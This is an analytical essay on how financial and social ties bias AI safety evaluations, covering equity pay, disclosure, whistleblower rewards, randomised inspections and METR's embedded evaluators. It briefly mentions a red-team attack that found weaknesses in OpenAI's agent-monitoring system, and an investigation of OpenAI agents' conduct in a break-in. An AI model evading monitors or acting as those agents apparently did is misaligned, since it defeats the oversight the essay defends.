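Developers' staff could fairly object that nobody in this field is neutral. An academic who has built a reputation on warning about AI, or on dismissing such warnings, would find it embarrassing to change her mind. A charity that studies catastrophic risks may raise less money if the risks turn out to be small. Todor Markov, the former OpenAI researcher who accused Sam Altman of lying, was working for a direct competitor at the time.

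METR is the outside evaluator whose conclusions matter most in the Opus 5.5 case, and it also has ties to developers. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it reports on its research page that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the credits that pay for running a model. Without access it could do much less of its work. To assess OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

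SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would usually have to withdraw. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

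Friendships and a need for access are good reasons not to treat METR as a government regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings. METR said in May that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate, and in November that the company's public August report understated what was happening. Its ties to the company did not prevent either criticism, though they could have softened the wording or made METR less willing to press a point.

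Donations from employees could create a less visible financial tie between developers and outside evaluators in future. Much of the equity that Anthropic's employees have pledged to charity may go to AI safety research. If some of it reached outside evaluators, an organisation that had never taken money from Anthropic could still depend on a high Anthropic share price. A rule against payments from developers would not cover these donations, so evaluators would also have to disclose large gifts from developers' employees.

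Everyone has some interest, but those interests aren't equal. A researcher with $8 million in vested options in one company has far more at stake in a single test result than an academic who might lose a small part of next year's grant. Interests also point in different directions. If a charity that raises money by warning about AI and a researcher who owns shares in a developer agree that a model is safe, that is more convincing than agreement between two shareholders, because the charity had a reason to disagree.

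### Why many colleagues are not many opinions

Combining many people's estimates usually makes the result more accurate, because some guess too high and others too low. It helps much less when they all tend to make the same mistakes. If a company answers doubts about one researcher's independence by pointing out that a hundred of her colleagues agree with her, the value of their agreement therefore depends on how far they tend to make the same mistakes as her.

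Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, written ρ. If ρ is 0, knowing one person's error reveals nothing about anyone else's. If it is 1, everyone's errors rise and fall together. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, each with errors of variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and every pair's errors correlate at ρ. The variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

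The average of m people whose errors are unrelated has a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many separate opinions the group is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 colleagues and a ρ of 0.3, the answer is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about three.

| Colleagues who agree | Separate opinions if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
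| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However many colleagues join, their judgements can never be worth more than 1 ÷ ρ separate opinions, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a ρ of 0.3, going from 100 colleagues to 1,000 adds less than a tenth of one opinion. Five outsiders would add far more if their errors were unrelated to the staff's. Even if the outsiders' errors also correlated with one another at 0.3, they would be worth 2.3 separate opinions, and combining them with the 100 colleagues, using suitable weights, would give about 5.5.

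The value of 0.3 is only illustrative, because nobody knows the right figure for alignment researchers. Measuring it would require checking many predictions by the same people against what happened. But it is probably well above zero within a single company, because colleagues use the same test results and monitoring tools, and hear one another's arguments before forming their own views. Outsiders who read the same papers, or share an office with developers' staff, will make some of the same mistakes.

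The formula also assumes that everyone is equally skilled. The researcher who ran a crucial experiment may know more about it than all the colleagues who read her summary. An outsider who can talk to only a few people would often learn more from her, from someone who tried to prove her wrong and from someone at another organisation than from collecting another 50 signatures.

Averaging many researchers' judgements would not remove a bias that comes from a shared financial stake, even if their other errors were unrelated. Suppose a model deceives users in 12 per cent of difficult cases, and owning shares leads each researcher to underestimate the rate by five percentage points, on top of her random errors. As more researchers are added, the random errors cancel out and the average estimate approaches 7 per cent. With 1,000 researchers, it would look very precise but still be about five points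 too low.

The experiments on honest judgement do not show how far equity shifts an alignment researcher's estimate, so outsiders cannot correct for it by adding a fixed amount. They need some opinions from people who do not hold equity in the developer.

### How much weight typical speakers deserve

The table below applies these ideas to people an outsider is likely to hear from. Details about a particular speaker can raise or lower the grades.

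| Speaker | As a witness to what happened | As a judge of whether a model is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with equity who says her employer's model is safe | Strong if she gives details that others can check | Weak |
| The same employee who says the evidence of safety is inadequate | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Many employees who sign the same reassurance | Good evidence that the view is common among staff | Only a little stronger than one employee |
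| Recent leaver with no relevant equity and no restriction on criticism | Strong for her own work, weaker for newer models | Moderate to strong if she worked on safety testing |
| Recent leaver who still owns shares in the developer or has joined a competitor | Strong for her own work if she gives details | Moderate if her view goes against that interest, otherwise weak |
| Outside evaluator with good access and no equity | Strong for what it tested or saw | Strong, but less so if the developer hid key evidence or could block publication |
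| Academic with no equity and no access | Weak | Moderate on whether a published argument holds together |

By these standards, Anthropic's "low" rating for Opus 5.5 is a weak judgement by experts with a stake in the result, supported by a moderate one from METR. METR had the expertise and held no equity, but it worked only from the internal report and gave Anthropic a veto. A regulator could reasonably take this as evidence that the risk is low, but should want outside tests of the model's alignment before treating the question as settled.

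One person's claims can deserve different grades. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, and resigned in autumn 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and reports that he blamed their culture. He is a strong witness to how OpenAI wrote those reports and what, if anything, its staff left out. His view of whether the culture is safe enough deserves some weight, but less until he says whether he still owns OpenAI shares and whether he has signed anything that limits what he can criticise. His old job gives him no special authority on whether AI could wipe out humanity, which thezvi says is not his main worry.

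## Making employed researchers' doubts easier to voice and to believe

David Robinson could make his criticism of OpenAI easier to assess just by disclosing what shares he owns and what agreements he has signed. Researchers who still work for a developer have less control over their own credibility, because their employer decides how it pays them, whom they may talk to and what outside reviewers may publish. Most remedies therefore depend on a company or a government.

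### Cash instead of equity

In 2024, Adam Scholl proposed that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash rather than equity. This would reduce the suppression of doubts, and would also reduce bias to the extent that money causes it. The hypothetical researcher with 140,000 options would lose about $3.5 million if her finding brought Anthropic's share price down by 30 per cent. If the company had paid her in cash, she would lose nothing unless it dismissed her. The company would have to pay the cash as she earned it, though, because a large bonus that she would forfeit by resigning would tie her to the company as firmly as unvested shares do.

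One commenter favoured paying evaluators in cash rather than shares, but relayed the objection that an evaluator who owns shares is easier to believe when she calls for a halt, because she stands to lose money herself. Colleagues may also accept a costly decision more readily from someone with the same financial stake than from someone on a separate pay scheme. Another commenter replied that an evaluator should simply estimate the risk, and the company should then do what it had promised in advance. If the company's response depends on how loyal she seems, this commenter argued, its process is already broken. The first commenter agreed, but did not expect companies to have a working process.

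Both were thinking mainly about what happens after an alarm. Pay also affects how often evaluators raise one, and what outsiders can infer when they don't. Suppose a listener starts at even odds that a model is dangerous, and that evaluators behave as follows:

| | Paid in equity | Paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the model is dangerous | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of an alarm if it is safe | 2% | 10% |
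| Listener's confidence that it is dangerous after an alarm | 91% | 86% |
| Listener's confidence that it is safe after no alarm | 55% | 69% |

With these invented numbers, an alarm from an evaluator who holds equity is slightly more convincing, but evaluators paid in cash catch three times as many dangerous models, and their silence is better evidence that a model is safe. Equity would be the better choice only if evaluators already raised the alarm reliably and executives ignored them.

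In the same discussion, someone estimated that a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large AI company earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand such people would cost roughly $600 million a year. But another participant pointed out that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations, and for 100 evaluators it would cost $60 million. Anthropic held about $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Even if pay had risen tenfold since the estimate, replacing the equity of 100 evaluators would use about half a per cent of that cash each year.

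Growth in the value of shares is a harder problem than affordability. Options over Anthropic shares worth $100,000 at the average exercise price for 2024 were worth $6.3 million at the listing. A colleague who had taken $100,000 in cash instead would still have had about $100,000. A company can pay evaluators cash equal to the value of shares on the day it grants them, but it cannot also match the shares' later gains without giving evaluators the same stake in its success. Some good researchers would therefore avoid evaluation jobs, which would worsen selection.

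Carlsmith, who took the equity himself, separated four arrangements that people tend to run together:

- Nobody at the company holds equity. This is the only one that reaches the executives who decide on releases. At the pay estimated in 2024, it would cost Anthropic about $3.2 billion a year for its 5,300 employees.
- Safety staff get cash, and their total pay stays comparable with everyone else's. This is what Scholl seems to have had in mind.
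- Safety staff simply earn much less. The conflict shrinks, but so does the number of strong researchers who want the job.
- Safety staff face informal pressure to refuse their equity. It costs the company nothing, and the people who respond to the pressure are probably those whom money influences least.

A company that chose the second arrangement would have to define who counts as safety staff, and moving between teams would become more awkward. Commenters also suggested stranger schemes, including one in which evaluators would earn nothing until events proved them right and then win a huge prize. That would exclude anyone without savings, and if only correct warnings won the prize, evaluators would have a reason to overestimate danger. No frontier developer is known to have adopted any of these arrangements.

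Researchers who already own shares could sell them, though lock-ups and trading plans make that slow. US officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can defer the capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds, and legislators could extend the same relief to safety staff. Someone with a stake could also recuse herself from a decision. Recusal works in court because another judge is usually available, but at a developer it would mostly pass decisions from one shareholder to another. It would make more sense once a company paid some evaluators only in cash, because a co-founder with billions in shares could then leave the risk rating to them.

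### Disclosing a stake

Disclosing a conflict of interest costs far less than changing anyone's pay, but it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers wanted a high guess learned about the conflict.

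Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6, compared with $3 for those who didn't. But the advice was $4 higher, so their guesses still ended up about a dollar higher, which was what the advisers wanted. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected a discount, or because they felt that exaggerating was fair once the guesser had been warned.

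Later experiments had more mixed results. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, since refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose one tended to avoid it and gave less biased advice.

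An alignment researcher who already has equity grants can't avoid a conflict as easily as those advisers could, but she can sell some shares or decline new ones, and a disclosure rule might push her to do so. The rule would probably work best if the developer published researchers' holdings in the system card, instead of leaving each researcher to announce her own conflict. The card could state how many people contributed to the risk rating, and how many of them held less than $1 million in the company's equity, between $1 million and $10 million, or more. Broad bands without names would protect their privacy, though in a very small team colleagues could still work out which band each person was in.

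Readers would still not know how much to discount the rating, and the guessers in the coin experiment had the same difficulty. Disclosure is therefore more useful when readers can compare the rating with one from somebody without a stake. METR says it discloses, in its reports on companies, any conflict of interest it could not remove. Developers do not routinely disclose such conflicts for the staff behind a system card.

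### Releases and published policies

Releasing former staff from non-disparagement clauses addresses only the suppression of doubts, and has little downside for a company beyond the criticism that may follow. OpenAI did this for most of its former staff in 2024. Anthropic has made a similar promise, but only for safety concerns. By 2026 both companies had also published whistleblowing policies, although Anthropic's policy deals with breaches of its own safety rules. The position at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is less clear.

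Such promises fail if staff don't believe them, and outsiders may not notice, because a researcher who distrusts the policy is as quiet as one who has no doubts. A developer could help by publishing how many safety concerns its staff raised each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them left within 12 months. If several hundred safety staff had raised no concerns, outsiders would have good reason to suspect the policy wasn't working.

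### An office that rewards whistleblowers

Company policies leave the employer in charge of complaints about itself. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a government office that would receive reports from across the AI industry, investigate them, and reward and protect the people who make them.

They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and money played a part in 27 per cent of cases. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent. (The ranges allow for cases with missing information.) Half made their first report to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last one to someone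 outside it.

The sample contains only famous cases in which the report succeeded, so it offers little direct evidence about people who kept quiet. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, but a reward might have persuaded the employees who said nothing. Beri and Baker point to experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing, though the evidence is mixed on whether money weakens moral motives.

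Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports. They suggest a higher percentage for AI whistleblowers, who may be giving up unusually lucrative careers, unless the penalties are very large. The reward must stay below the penalty, or an employee and her company could agree to break the law, collect the reward and split the profit.

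The hypothetical researcher would lose $3.2 million in unvested options if reporting cost her her job. If her reward were 20 per cent of the penalty, she would need a penalty of $16 million to break even, and much more if she might lose the case. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so one violation would earn her at most $200,000. But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill that Senator Grassley introduced offers rewards. Such rewards also require the company to have broken a rule, so they would not help a researcher who thinks a lawful release is dangerous.

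A reward also makes the whistleblower less believable, since she gains if the authorities accept her claim. This is tolerable if the office checks her evidence before acting. The Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and made awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm as long as they rarely succeed, but separating them from true ones takes staff. Critics say the Commission's team of 30 to 50 is far too small. An AI office would also need people who could tell a dangerous test result from an ordinary one, and developers would compete to hire them.

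The other proposals include protection from dismissal, anonymous reporting through a lawyer or an online platform, and an advice service for people unsure whether what they have seen counts as a violation. The advice service could be very useful in AI, where a researcher may not know whether an odd result breaks any rule. These measures would not correct bias, because a researcher who has persuaded herself that a result is harmless would see no reason to report it.

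### Hiding who reported

Anonymity can fail even if nobody leaks the whistleblower's name. If only three researchers at a company saw an alarming result and a regulator inspects their team a week later, the company can guess that one of the three reported it.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose that the authority choose inspections partly at random, so that the company cannot be sure whether a report prompted a visit. They assume a worst case in which the company knows exactly how the authority chooses, sees every inspection, and knows about every report except the one it is trying to detect.

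The protection depends on a number, δ (delta), which limits how far one report can change the probability of any pattern of inspections. If the company thinks beforehand that the researcher reported with probability π, the chance that it guesses correctly after watching the inspections is at most:

max(π, 1 − π) + δ × min(π, 1 − π)

The first term is the company's success rate if it ignores the inspections and guesses the more likely answer. Suppose δ is 0.1. If the company thought she was equally likely to have reported or not, the inspections could raise its success rate from 50 to at most 55 per cent. If it thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that she had reported, they could raise the rate from 90 to at most 91 per cent. The improvement is never more than δ/2, whatever the company believed beforehand.

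The simplest way to add randomness is to pick a target at random some of the time and otherwise inspect whichever has the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that this is nearly useless. With five targets and a δ of 0.1, the authority would have to choose at random at least 87.5 per cent of the time, so it would inspect the target with the most reports no more than 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if it ignored the reports.

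They would instead add random noise to a running count of the reports about each target, and inspect the target with the highest noisy count. The count restarts after an inspection. Noise can easily reverse a lead of one report but will seldom reverse a lead of 50, so the authority usually finds a target that many people are complaining about. The noise must grow in proportion to √log T, where T is the number of inspections, so planning for 120 inspections instead of 12 requires about 40 per cent more noise. In simulations, this method did substantially better than choosing blindly.

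The guarantee covers each report separately, so a researcher who files four reports gets only a quarter of the protection. It also covers only the choice of target. If inspectors arrive and ask for a dataset that only three people had seen, the randomness no longer protects anyone.

The larger difficulty is that the guarantee limits a report's effect however good its evidence is. If the limit is 10 percentage points, a lone researcher with excellent evidence of danger can raise the probability of an inspection by only 10 points. The method suits a stream of complaints about, say, skipped tests. A report that a model is about to cause a disaster needs a faster route, and the person who makes it will be easier to identify. No AI regulator is known to use the method.

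### Asking staff in confidence

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews in which an independent firm checks whether a developer is following its own safety rules. The firm could be a large accounting practice, a specialist evaluator such as METR, or both together. Its sources could include interviews with staff. If it interviewed everyone, it could hear researchers' doubts without a whistleblower having to come forward.

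Employees sometimes tell such reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management, so these reviews would reduce suppression. But Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship as a practical obstacle. A researcher who thinks her manager will see the notes has no more reason to be candid than before. The interviewer would have to interview people alone, choose whom to interview, and report the answers without names. Interviewing people who had recently left would also correct for some of the selection in who stays.

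A particularly useful question would be, "Would you have given this model the published risk rating, a higher one or a lower one?" If 40 people worked on a rating of "low" and 15 of them privately preferred a higher one, readers should know that. The question would need careful wording. In criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to a survey on model use partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Answers would still reflect any bias the staff shared.

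Reviews take staff time and money, and a reviewer with access to secrets can leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A compliance review also doesn't show whether the rules are good, since a company can follow a weak framework perfectly.

By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. METR has already used interviews for a related purpose, checking a company's risk assessment. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, it interviewed key employees and read an unredacted draft of the internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Seeing the draft lets an outsider check whether criticism was removed before publication. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers routinely allow private interviews with staff,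 according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

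This could help with all three distortions. Researchers can mention a doubt over lunch to someone who does not report to their manager. The evaluators own no Anthropic equity, so they have less reason to interpret an unclear result favourably. They can also replace some of the critical judgement that a company loses when its doubters resign. But people who share an office for months make friends, and the experiments on advisers suggest that taking someone's side can distort judgement even without payment.

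Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly that a redaction is unjustified without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits. Clubic reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects secrets but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the team's reasoning.

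Only METR has this level of access. NDTV describes two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If it publishes a favourable review, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one.

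The terms took some bargaining. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described OpenAI's matching arrangement as a promise. OpenAI did let one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its agents. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses. The test was useful, but it had a fixed subject and an end date, whereas an embedded team can follow up something it overhears.

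### The investigation at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much depends on the terms of access. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher examined what OpenAI's agents had done and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

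OpenAI first invited them for two days. After they asked how it had put the datasets together, it invited them back for two more. In their second draft, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them for another two days and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. So merely telling the company what they would have to list as a limitation seems to have got them better evidence.

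The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They couldn't read it all in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope.

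OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the outline of the agreement. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise in the report.

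METR admitted in a footnote to its report that it depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. The admission is credible because it made the report look less independent.

An investigation like this gives outsiders evidence that does not depend on trusting OpenAI's staff. It is less helpful to an OpenAI researcher who has doubts, because the investigators were working on seven agreed questions about the agents and had no general mandate to hear complaints.

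### Trustees without shares

A researcher whose managers have dismissed her doubts may want to take them to someone more senior who does not profit from the release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to offering this. International Business Times reports that it has five financially disinterested trustees, whose special share lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. The share pays them nothing, and they cannot sell it.

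The trustees do not decide whether Anthropic releases a model. They also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so they would have to work through the directors they elect. Those directors may own shares, since Anthropic's lock-up terms covered directors' holdings.

Even the trust's board majority is less secure than it sounds. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust alone elects three directors, and other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president,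 Daniela Amodei, on that committee. If this account is right, the founders could block the trust's choice of the deciding director when they disagreed with the trust.

The trustees' expertise is another weak point. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, comes from global health, and thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. People with those backgrounds may ask good questions, but they would need alignment researchers to tell them whether the answers were sound. It would help if the researchers could brief them without an executive in the room.

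### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

Equity is only one way to make an evaluator dependent, so it helps to ask who funds each body and who could get rid of it.

| Body | Where its money comes from | Who could end its role |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own safety team | The developer | The developer |
| Compliance reviewer | Usually fees from the developer | The developer, if the review is voluntary |
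| METR's team at Anthropic | Donations to METR | Anthropic, because the arrangement is voluntary |
| METR and Redwood's investigators at OpenAI | Donations, plus free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing from Anthropic's shares | The founders and employees can overrule it together |
| Government whistleblower office | Public funds | Legislators |

METR's finances look stronger than its legal position. It secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and it refuses donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. This policy rules out the most direct way for Anthropic's newly rich staff to fund their own evaluator, but an employee could still give to a pooled fund that later chose to support METR.

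Money also affects selection. Beth Barnes of METR wrote, while appealing for donations, that METR competes with the developers for staff and that their soaring pay makes recruitment harder. A researcher who has lost faith in her employer can continue her work at a well-funded evaluator. If outside organisations can't afford her, she may stay and keep quiet, or leave the field.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank, unlike an AI developer, cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them. Until a law gives AI evaluators the same standing, a developer could make it harder to dismiss them by promising to give several months' notice, explain the decision publicly, and let the evaluators publish a final report on the same terms as their other reports.
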